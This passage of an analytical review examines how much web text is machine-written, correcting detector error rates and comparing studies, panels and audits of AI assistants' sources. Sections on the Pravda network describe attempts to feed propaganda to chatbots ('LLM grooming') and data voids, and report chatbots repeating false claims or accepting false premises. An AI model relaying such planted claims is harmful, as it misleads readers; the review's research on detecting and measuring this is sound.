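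Pangram, a commercial detector, did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in a small test that mixed new Wix posts with pages from 2014. But running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan kept the cheaper detector and describe their percentages as lower bounds.

### What a 1% error rate does

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds harmless, but its effect depends on how much machine-written text there is to find. He and Govindan give the example of a web on which 5% of sites are machine-written. Out of 10,000 sites, that makes 500 machine-written and 9,500 human-written. A detector that misses nothing and wrongly flags 1% of human-written sites will flag:

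- 500 machine-written sites
- 95 human-written sites (1% of 9,500)

Of the 595 flagged sites, 95 are mistakes, or about one in six. The share of mistakes is higher with real detectors because they also miss some machine-written text. With its false-positive rate set to 1%, the detector Binoculars misses about 27% of the machine-written texts in RAID, a standard benchmark. If it missed the same share of the 500 machine-written sites, it would find only 365, and about one in five flagged sites would be a mistake.

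He and Govindan reduce this problem by judging a site on 15 pages instead of one. They remove menus and repeated text, score each page with Binoculars, and give the spread of scores to a second, very simple classifier, so one odd page has little influence. With one page per site, the method missed about 15% of machine-written test sites. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites, which in the example would mean 11 mistakes instead of 95. The low miss rate applies to text from older models, as the Wix test showed.

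### Correcting the count

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct the share of pages it flags. Call the flagged share q and the true share p. The flagged pages consist of the machine-written pages that the detector catches and the human-written pages that it flags by mistake:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

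p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction changes Graphite's result only slightly, from a flagged share of 49.9% to an estimate of 49.6%. Its three detectors had an average false-positive rate of 1.7% on articles from before ChatGPT and missed an average of 1.1% of machine-written test articles. When half the texts are machine-written, false positives and misses at these rates almost cancel out.

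*The uneven rise* makes the same calculation in more detail. It estimates separate false-positive rates by language, text length, domain ending and how well linked a site is, and accounts for the uncertainty in those rates in its final figure. Bestvater and colleagues report the flagged share without correcting it, as do Dolezal and colleagues.

### Why one study found 10% and another 24%

Both the Pew essay and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* rely mainly on Open Pangram and draw on the same archive, only a month apart. One possible explanation for the gap is that the detector misses many machine-written pages and only the second study corrects for them. The formula can test this. With 10% of pages flagged and a false-positive rate of 1%, a true share of 24% requires

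0.24 = (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (sensitivity + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / (sensitivity − 0.01)

To explain the gap, Open Pangram's sensitivity would have to be about 0.39, meaning that it missed six in ten machine-written pages. *The uneven rise* measured a sensitivity of 0.72 on the English texts in RAID. Correcting Pew's 10% for that sensitivity raises it to about 13%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

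Accounting for language widens the gap. The 24% figure is an average over all languages. The share is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, so the fair comparison with Pew's 10% is about 33%. Sensitivity would have to fall to 0.28 to explain that difference. The non-English figure is less certain than the English one, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English machine-written texts in a benchmark, and other reasonable versions of the model give shares from 13% to 18%.

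The choice of eligible pages explains much more. *The uneven rise* could analyse only the 58% of captures with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes pages such as logins. Pew scored every English page it collected, including homepages, forums and category pages, according to Search Engine Journal. People have less reason to use a language model for such pages. If the excluded pages contained no machine-written text, the English share across all captures would be roughly 58% of 33%, or 19%. The paper calculates that its detector would flag between 13% and 19% of all English captures. It presents this range as bracketing Pew's result, but Pew's 10% is below the range.

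The strictness of the detector probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Open Pangram gives each page a score, and researchers choose how high a score must be to count as machine-written. The Pew Research Center chose its cut-off to match the results of the commercial Pangram 3.3, and flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise* used a cut-off that flagged 4.5% of early English pages. A looser cut-off catches more machine-written pages but also flags more human-written ones. Neither study measures how sensitive the detector is at Pew's setting, so the size of this effect is unknown.

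The 24% figure is also less certain than its published 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. In the statistical model, the detectors' error rates change once, after 2021, and then stay constant. When the researchers let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not determine from the data which version was correct. A growing number of flags may mean that more pages are machine-written, or that human-written pages have changed in ways that produce more false positives.

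The second detector, Binoculars, contributed little. In recent archives it flagged only 8–13% of the English pages that Open Pangram flagged. This is consistent with the Wix test, and it makes the estimate heavily dependent on one detector.

Some evidence of growth does not depend on detectors. Bestvater and colleagues counted habits of style in pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. People may have picked up these habits from chatbots, so the counts can't be converted into a share of machine-written pages, but they also suggest that machine-written text has increased.

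### A flat share of new articles and a rising total

*The uneven rise* found growth speeding up over a period when Graphite found none. Both can be right because Graphite measures the machine-written share of each quarter's new articles, while *The uneven rise* measures the machine-written share of the whole archive, including old pages.

Imagine an archive of 1,000 human-written pages that gains 200 new pages a year, half of them machine-written. The share among new pages is 50% every year. The share of the whole archive keeps rising:

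| After | Machine-written pages | All pages | Share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 1,200 | 8.3% |
| 2 years | 200 | 1,400 | 14.3% |
| 3 years | 300 | 1,600 | 18.8% |

The same arithmetic lies behind Pew's two results, 10% of all pages and over a third of those published since ChatGPT.

The example is only a partial explanation, because its yearly gains shrink while the real ones grew. Part of the acceleration occurs because the slower period includes the months just after ChatGPT's release, when few new pages were machine-written. Machine-written text may also still be spreading on pages that Graphite excludes, such as descriptions of products and services.

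Some owners of older sites have changed how they write, too. A study by He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. On 14% of the sites, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites met the same test.

Graphite suspects that the plateau in its data arose because publishers found that machine-written articles do badly in search, but its data don't show whether this is true. A plateau could also appear if newer models escaped the detectors, although Graphite's three detectors caught at least 95% of test articles from each of GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Graphite tested only unedited model output, however. If publishers have learned to edit their drafts in ways that hide the signs of machine writing, those articles would be counted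 as human-written.

Estimates for new websites are lower than Graphite's for articles. Dolezal and colleagues put the share at about 35% by mid-2025, and He and Govindan put it at 25% for the first half of that year. This order makes sense because people have more reason to use a language model for an article than for a typical page, and He and Govindan count a site only if most of its text is machine-written.

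### Where the machine-written text is

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* groups websites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that other well-linked sites link to. In the lowest-scoring group, which contains 90% of all domains, 27.5% of pages were machine-written in August 2026. In the highest-scoring group, which contains a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% were. Differences in language, page length and domain ending explain almost none of this gap.

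The least-linked sites are not necessarily spam. The two lowest groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Florida branch of the Elks, a fraternal order. These two groups hold 70% of the pages, so their share of the growth since 2021, 79%, is only somewhat larger than their share of pages.

PageRank is also a rough guide to how often people would come across a page. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of the time on the most-linked group, although it holds only about 4% of the pages. Less than 24% of the text they saw would therefore be machine-written.

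Despite their different totals, the two page-level studies agree closely on which kinds of domain contain the most machine-written text.

| Domain ending | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In both columns, the .com figure is about twice the .org figure and far above those for .edu and .gov. Comparisons between groups seem to hold even when a change in method shifts the overall level by a factor of three.

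Sites that are mostly machine-written also appear in search results. In He and Govindan's test of Bing, run between February and August 2025, 43.8% of how-to questions returned at least one such site in the top ten, and 63.5% returned at least one in the top 20. These sites made up a much smaller share of all results. The 2,470 sites appeared about six times each, accounting for some 15,000 of roughly 200,000 results, or 7.5%. The true share is probably higher, because more than two-thirds of the sites in the results did not have enough suitable text to classify. Bing ranked the machine-written sites only slightly lower than other sites, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11. How-to questions are a natural target for content farms, so the result may not hold for other kinds of search.

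He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive on about 80% of the machine-written sites in the Common Crawl sample, against 60% of other sites. These include the sites of plumbers and clinics that have used a language model to describe their services, but some closely resemble the content farms that journalists have uncovered. Each of the 18 sites with 290,000 posts credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites share the same source code, carry no advertising and link to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links.

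The Bing sample also shows the trade in old domains on a larger scale than the case reports could. Two-thirds of its mostly machine-written sites had existed before 2023, and about a third of those had been nearly empty or had stood idle for years. CGS.org once belonged to a nonprofit that studied government, but later hosted articles on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

### Accuracy and diversity

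Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as machine-written text spread, though none of these five studies measures how much of the web is false or fraudulent. They used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each page, and 50 paid annotators looked for evidence for or against them. For each month, the researchers compared the share of claims that the evidence contradicted with the amount of machine-written text. They found no significant relationship. Months with more machine-written text tended to have slightly fewer errors, but a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance (r = −0.19, p = 0.27).

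This is weak evidence that machine-written pages are as accurate as others. Each annotator checked claims from five articles, which comes to fewer than eight articles a month, and a sample that small could miss a substantial rise in errors. The measure also excludes claims for which annotators found too little evidence either way, which would probably include an invented quotation from an invented local resident.

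The same team found clearer signs that the web is becoming more uniform. They converted each page's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar pairs of pages were. Machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another than human-written pages were, but both groups were very diverse. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.070 for machine-written pages and 0.053 for human-written ones. Average similarity was higher in months with more machine-written text (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). The team also tested whether writing styles were converging, by comparing the three-letter sequences that pages use, and found no significant change. However, 83% of the American adults surveyed for the study agreed that individual styles were giving way to a uniform voice.

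Tone changed the most, with machine-written pages scoring about twice as high for positive sentiment as human-written ones. Language models tend to write cheerfully, but so do people writing sales copy, and He and Govindan's results suggest that machine-written sites are more often commercial. Dolezal and colleagues did not compare pages of the same type, so their figures cannot separate the effect of the writer from that of the subject. The monthly correlations have a similar weakness, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the amount of machine-written text.

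## Audience panels and audits of what readers are shown

Audience panels and audits come closer than web samples to measuring what readers see. A web sample counts an article that nobody opens as much as one that a million people read.

### French readers of AI-generated news sites

Médiamétrie, which measures audiences for French media, automatically records the web use of 20,000 panellists on computers, phones and tablets. It weights the results to match the population and adjusts them with traffic counts from the sites. Krug and Manach used this panel to study the 251 sites on Next's list that had been among the 1,000 sites Discover recommended most. Médiamétrie could measure 231 of them, and panellists visited 186 of those between January and October 2025.

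In October, 15.7 million people, or 24.5% of the population, visited at least one of the sites. Together, the sites would have been the eighth most visited news site in France. Their monthly audience stayed between 13.8 and 16.0 million during the year. But people spent very little time on them, based on figures for an average day in October.

| | News sites | AI-generated news sites |
|---|---|---|
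| Visitors | 17.252 million | 1.732 million |
| Pages viewed | 170.819 million | 4.355 million |
| Pages per visitor | 10 | 3 |
| Time per visitor | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
| Time per page | 1 min 8 s | 25 s |

The AI-generated sites had 2.5% as many page views as the news sites (4.355 ÷ 170.819). Visitors spent 1.1% as much time on them, about 36,000 hours a day compared with 3.2 million on the news sites. These totals come from multiplying visitors by minutes.

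Sites can reach many people who spend little time on them, because a monthly total counts each person once, whether that person opens one page or a thousand. At 1.732 million visitors a day, the sites had 53.7 million daily visits in October, or an average of 3.4 days for each of the 15.7 million people who visited. At 1 minute 15 seconds a day, the average visitor spent a little over four minutes that month on all the sites combined.

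Such brief visits are enough for a business that earns money whenever an advert loads. They are also consistent with people tapping a headline in a feed and soon leaving. In 77% of cases, panellists had been on a Google page other than Gmail just before visiting one of the sites. Médiamétrie did not record whether they clicked a link there, and the figure does not separate Discover from search. A high share was almost inevitable because Krug and Manach chose the sites for their success in Discover. The other 8,600 or so sites on Next's list may depend on Google much less.

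Older people are over-represented among visitors to the AI-generated sites. In October, 37.5% of people aged 50 to 64 and 36.7% of those aged 65 and over visited at least one, compared with 9.2% of those aged 15 to 24. This is only partly because older people read more news. On an average day, people aged 65 and over made up 43% of visitors to the AI-generated sites, 35% of visitors to news sites and 23% of all internet users. Stories about pensions and savings may attract them, though this can't be confirmed from the panel data. Few visitors rely on AI-generated sites alone, since 84% of a day's visitors also went to a news site that day.

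The audience is concentrated on a few sites. Only 3% of the visited sites had more than 2 million visitors in October, while 87% had fewer than 250,000. One publisher reached 7.3 million people through its sites. The panel is large enough that the 24.5% figure has a sampling error of less than one percentage point. Its estimates for small sites are much rougher because each panellist represents about 3,200 people. The estimate for a site with 32,000 visitors, for example, is based on only about ten panellists.

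Médiamétrie counts visits to sites that Next considers wholly or partly AI-generated. People may have written some of the pages, and nobody checked how many pages were false. The panel also misses people who read a false headline in Discover and scroll past it. The tools Coles used for the British stories estimate possible views rather than visits, so they can count people who never saw the stories.

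### Machine-written pages among the sources of AI assistants

Visits are an even poorer measure of what AI assistants show, since a reader can read an answer without opening any of its sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, therefore examined the sources themselves. They put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using the same web pages as ordinary users. The 257 questions on health and 175 on politics came from a collection of questions that people had asked AI search tools in spring 2025. That collection had no suitable questions about the environment, so the 280 on that topic came from users of a climate chatbot in 2023.

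The answers cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154 of them, which they ran through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram classified 3,056 of these pages, or 16%, as machine-written. This share differed considerably among the four assistants.

| Assistant | Machine-written pages cited | Share of its cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,614 | 27.8% |
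| Gemini | 782 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 472 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 765 | 7.3% |

By topic, the shares were 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11% for politics. These cannot be compared with the overall 16%, because they are shares of all cited pages, including those whose text the researchers could not extract. They also count a machine-written page once for each assistant that cited it. ChatGPT's 7.3% is also a share of all the pages it cited, including those Pangram could not test. Copilot ranks highest regardless of these choices. It cited about twice as many machine-written pages as any other assistant, but little more than half as many pages overall as ChatGPT.

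Most of the machine-written pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the machine-written pages. Some of the obscure sites look thoroughly automated. Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org, which Copilot favoured on environmental questions, and all 28 from factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool. But Pangram also flagged 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, and 61 of 520 from Reddit. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate, so the 16% figure does not measure how many sources were bad.

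The true share of machine-written pages may be higher than 16%. In a separate test, Pangram missed 33 of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the share would be 0.16 ÷ 0.69, or about 23%. This estimate also depends on all 105 articles being machine-written, which nobody has confirmed.

The audit covers only questions in English, and the researchers removed those about countries other than the United States. They asked each assistant each question once. A citation does not show how much the cited page influenced the answer, and 8.8% of the answers cited nothing.

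### Search results and a different baseline

Graphite's *AI-Generated Content Does Not Perform In Search* seems to contradict this audit. In June 2025, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms. Another detector, Surfer, classified 14% of the English articles and lists in those results as machine-written, and only 7% of those ranked first. Graphite also asked ChatGPT and Perplexity questions based on 1,000 of the search terms, and 18% of the articles they cited were machine-written.

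The two studies' figures for citations, 16% and 18%, are almost the same. Allaham and Diakopoulos consider their figure high because they ask whether assistants can avoid machine-written sources. Graphite considers its figure low because it estimates that about half of new articles are machine-written. Machine-written text can make up a smaller share of an assistant's sources than of new articles and still be common among those sources.

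This agreement is partly luck, because the studies counted different things. Graphite looked only at articles and lists, in categories that included cryptocurrency and productivity. Allaham and Diakopoulos included every kind of page, from encyclopaedia entries to government sites. For ChatGPT alone, the two results differ, at 18% and 7.3%.

Graphite's percentages are also probably too high. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones in Graphite's tests. The correction formula from the previous section then gives:

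- all ranking articles: (0.14 − 0.042) ÷ (0.994 − 0.042) = 10%
- articles in first place: (0.07 − 0.042) ÷ 0.952 = 3%
- articles cited by assistants: (0.18 − 0.042) ÷ 0.952 = 14%

It is less clear that Google ranks machine-written articles lower because a machine wrote them. Search results include many old articles, while Graphite's estimate that half of articles are machine-written applies only to new ones. If four in five ranking articles were older than ChatGPT and half of the rest were machine-written, a search engine that ranked articles without regard to authorship would also show 10% machine-written articles. Graphite does not give the articles' ages.

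Graphite's researchers compared pairs of articles that ranked for the same search term, and the human-written one tended to rank higher. The comparison controls for subject but not for a website's age or reputation, and machine-written text is more common on sites with few links. Graphite acknowledges that it is hard to isolate one cause of a page's rank. It also has an interest in the result, because its clients might otherwise replace its work with cheap machine-written articles. A study by He and Govindan found almost no difference in Bing rankings between machine-written sites and others.

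### How Google's AI answers choose sources

Graphite's results suggest that assistants cite machine-written articles slightly more often than Google's search results include them. This may be partly because assistants use different sources. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared Google's ordinary search results, its AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini 2.5 Flash by sending 11,500 queries to each in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries that best represent real searches.

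The researchers measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number of different sources in both. For example, two lists of nine sources with three in common contain 15 different sources, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. The average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and search results, 0.16 between Gemini and search results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Any two of these products typically shared fewer than three sources out of about nine.

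The AI products relied less on popular websites than ordinary search did. The top source was among the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Publishers cause part of this difference. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, all of which block the crawler permission that Google uses for Gemini. AI Overviews also cited sites with this block less often than ordinary search did, although Google says the block does not affect AI Overviews.

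A less popular source can be as credible as a popular one, and Grossman and colleagues found only small differences in credibility between the sources in search and those in the AI products. For questions about American politicians, they looked up each source in Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. The share with questionable ratings was 10.6% in search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini, but only about half of the sources had a rating. The AI products were not significantly more likely than search to cite sites with security threats. The study did not test for machine-written text, so it cannot show whether less popular sources explain Graphite's small gap.

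The study does show that audits of assistants can be unstable. When the researchers ran the same query twice, the average similarity between the two lists was 0.78 for search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. An audit that runs each query once can still be used to estimate an average over hundreds of queries, but the result for any single query may be due to chance.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

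Grossman and colleagues also recorded an AI Overview that answered a question about who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua. It named Paul, although the match had not yet taken place and no reliable report of the result could exist. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said that Paul had won. The match result and CCTV's imaginary wristband are both examples of what researchers call a data void, a topic on which reliable pages are scarce, so that a search returns whatever else exists.

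Data voids are central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network as a group of about 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Its aim seems to be political influence rather than money. Few people read the sites directly, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. An audience panel would record few, if any, visits to such a site, but an AI assistant could still find it and repeat its claims to many more people.

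*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes a NewsGuard test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of responses, refuted them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). One of the questions was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise.

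NewsGuard concluded that the Pravda network was deliberately feeding chatbots, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that chatbots made mistakes. Sadeghi and Blachez point out that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but that figure does not measure how many entered a training corpus or appeared in search results. The network also copies its stories, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in the original. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, which shows that they retrieved the articles but not that they were trained on them.

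NewsGuard's May audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), found that the chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, including answers in which a chatbot declined to respond. In March, the figure was 34% without such answers and 52% (34% + 18%) with them. The chatbots may have improved, or the claims may have been easier to refute in May.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation with a different set of questions. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across all kinds of question, and data voids to produce them mainly for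 obscure ones.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media have debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Detailed claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

For example, no answer cited a Pravda site when the question was whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. A question about NATO generals killed by a particular missile in the city of Sumy is much narrower, and there is little reliable coverage of it. The wording may also matter. NewsGuard had asked why Zelensky banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. None of the 32 answers they received to that question cited a Pravda site, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

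Of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network, only four used a Pravda link to support one of the network's claims. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of conflicting reports, which still gives the sites undeserved credit.

These results support the data-void explanation for citations, but they explain the false answers less well. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never cited a Pravda site. It may have invented a confirmation, learned the claim in training or used a page it did not cite. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out invention. Their test is also weak evidence about training data, because a model can absorb a claim without citing the page it came from. With only 13 questions, one or two unusual ones could change the percentages considerably.

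The study's subtitle attributes the citations to "information gaps, not manipulation", but a propagandist can exploit a gap on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network does not seem to target gaps, because it reposts pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Copying everything will still fill many gaps, however, and other operations may try harder to fill them. The law and security website Lawfare describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads a story so widely through fringe outlets that it eventually appears in search results.

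### Newer audits of Russian propaganda

Later audits have used more questions and newer models, but their results differ even more widely. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). The investigation put more than 300 questions in five languages to four chatbots, and about one in five answers contained Russian sources, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025). These sources appeared more often when the question was biased or malicious. An answer can cite a Russian source to refute it, so the one-in-five figure does not measure how many answers were false.

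Another British think tank, Demos, collected 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Another 31% used the claims without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

The highest rate comes from an audit that tested only data voids, in this case claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about such claims. Claude repeated the claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that attributed a claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of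 the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all 128 answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all 128).

One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI asked Mistral this eight times and got a different answer each time, ranging from saying there was no evidence to stating the claim as fact.

GDI also tested whether the pro-Kremlin sites were the cause. When it excluded 191 of them from Claude's searches, they appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to show that exclusion has no effect, but Claude may have found the same claims on sites that were not excluded.

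*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest audit, which used software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that 6,000 questions to five models produced nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often. No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version of events, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

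| Audit | How the questions were chosen | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, from well-known to obscure | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71%, including answers with warnings |
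| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10% |

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the questions asked and in what counts as repeating a claim. The models also changed between early 2025 and late 2026, so the table cannot show a trend. On the main point, the evidence on balance favours the view of Alyukov and colleagues that assistants seldom endorse Russian propaganda on well-covered subjects and are much more likely to repeat it where reliable pages are missing.

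How often this misleads people depends on how often they ask about such subjects. Suppose that one question in 1,000 about Ukraine falls into a data void, and that the assistant states a false claim as fact in 30% of those cases. Then three answers in 10,000 mislead the reader. If one question in 20 falls into a data void, 150 answers in 10,000 do. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would let researchers replace these invented frequencies with real ones.

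## Experiments on ranking and AI recommendation

Audits record only which pages search engines and assistants pick, while controlled experiments can isolate what causes those choices. Most of these experiments use stored copies of web pages, which avoids exposing the public to new falsehoods but limits what researchers can learn about live search.

### Adding synthetic pages to real search results

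In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), all of the South Korean search company Naver, simulated a search engine whose pool of pages gradually fills with machine-written text. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing search, and downloaded ten pages that Google returned for each. Then they added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds. By the last round, 20 of the 30 pages for each question (67%) were synthetic.

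GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap language model, wrote the pages. In the first test, it was instructed to act as an SEO specialist, merge randomly selected original pages into one article, and include distinctive keywords from them. Content farms do something similar when they paraphrase pages that already rank well.

Either BM25 or an LLM ranker (GPT-5-nano again) then chose the top ten pages. GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from those ten and cited its sources, and the larger GPT-5-mini judged whether the answer matched the known one.

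| Ranker | Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of the top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| LLM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| LLM | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| LLM | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
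| LLM | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

The last round had 20 synthetic pages and ten originals, so a random ranking would have filled about 67% of the top ten with synthetic pages. BM25's top ten included about 8.1 of the synthetic pages (40%) and 1.9 of the originals (19%), so a synthetic page was about twice as likely as an original to reach the top ten.

The synthetic pages were good, so the answers did not get worse. GPT-5-mini found the correct answer in 66.8% of the synthetic pages, compared with 51.7% of the originals. An article that merges several pages can take the right answer from any of them. The experiment can't show whether rankers favour machine-written text as such, because the synthetic pages also had better content and more of the right keywords.

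Yu and colleagues call the takeover "retrieval collapse" to distinguish it from model collapse, which happens in training. They worry that steady accuracy hides a loss of independent sources. Twenty articles derived from the same ten pages add no new evidence, and an error in one original could spread to several of them and look well supported. The experiment measured the share of synthetic pages but not how varied they were.

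### Misleading pages

For the second test, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled 19.0% of BM25's top ten but only 0.09% of the LLM ranker's. At most 0.5% of the answers' citations were to misleading pages. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 67.9% with the LLM ranker. With 1,000 questions, changes this small could be due to chance.

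Only 19% of the pages BM25 selected were misleading, far below the 67% that random selection would give, although Yu and colleagues describe BM25 as critically vulnerable. On average, its ten selections included about 1.9 of the 20 misleading pages and 8.1 of the ten originals.

They also credit the LLM ranker with detecting the misleading pages. It rejected practically all of them, but probably not by checking facts. Despite the alterations, 38.4% of the misleading pages, or nearly eight of the 20 per question, still contained the correct answer. A ranker that sorted pages by truth would have accepted many of those and rejected about half of the originals.

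Relevance is a more likely reason. The originals were Google's top results for the question, while the misleading pages came from a generator that was not given those results. Each question also had exactly enough originals to fill the top ten, so the ranker never needed a misleading page to complete the list, as it might in a data void.

GPT-5 models wrote the synthetic pages, ranked the results, answered the questions and judged the answers, so they may have favoured their own style. The first test ended with about the same share of synthetic pages when BM25, a keyword-based formula, did the ranking, so that result doesn't depend on self-preference. The correctness figures might depend on it, because the judge came from the same model family as the writer.

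### Whether rankers favour machine-written text

Isolating the effect of authorship requires pairs of pages with the same content. To create such pairs, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts (the SciFact collection) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K) for *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. Human judges who compared samples of the pairs almost always found both versions equally relevant. The researchers mixed the versions and ran searches with BM25 and neural retrievers, which convert the query and each page into lists of numbers and rank pages by how closely the lists match.

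They scored each ranking twice, once counting only the human-written versions as right answers and once only the machine-written ones. The preference is the difference between the two scores divided by their average. One neural retriever, ANCE, scored 15.3 for human and 24.7 for machine-written abstracts in first place:

(15.3 − 24.7) / 20.0 = −47%

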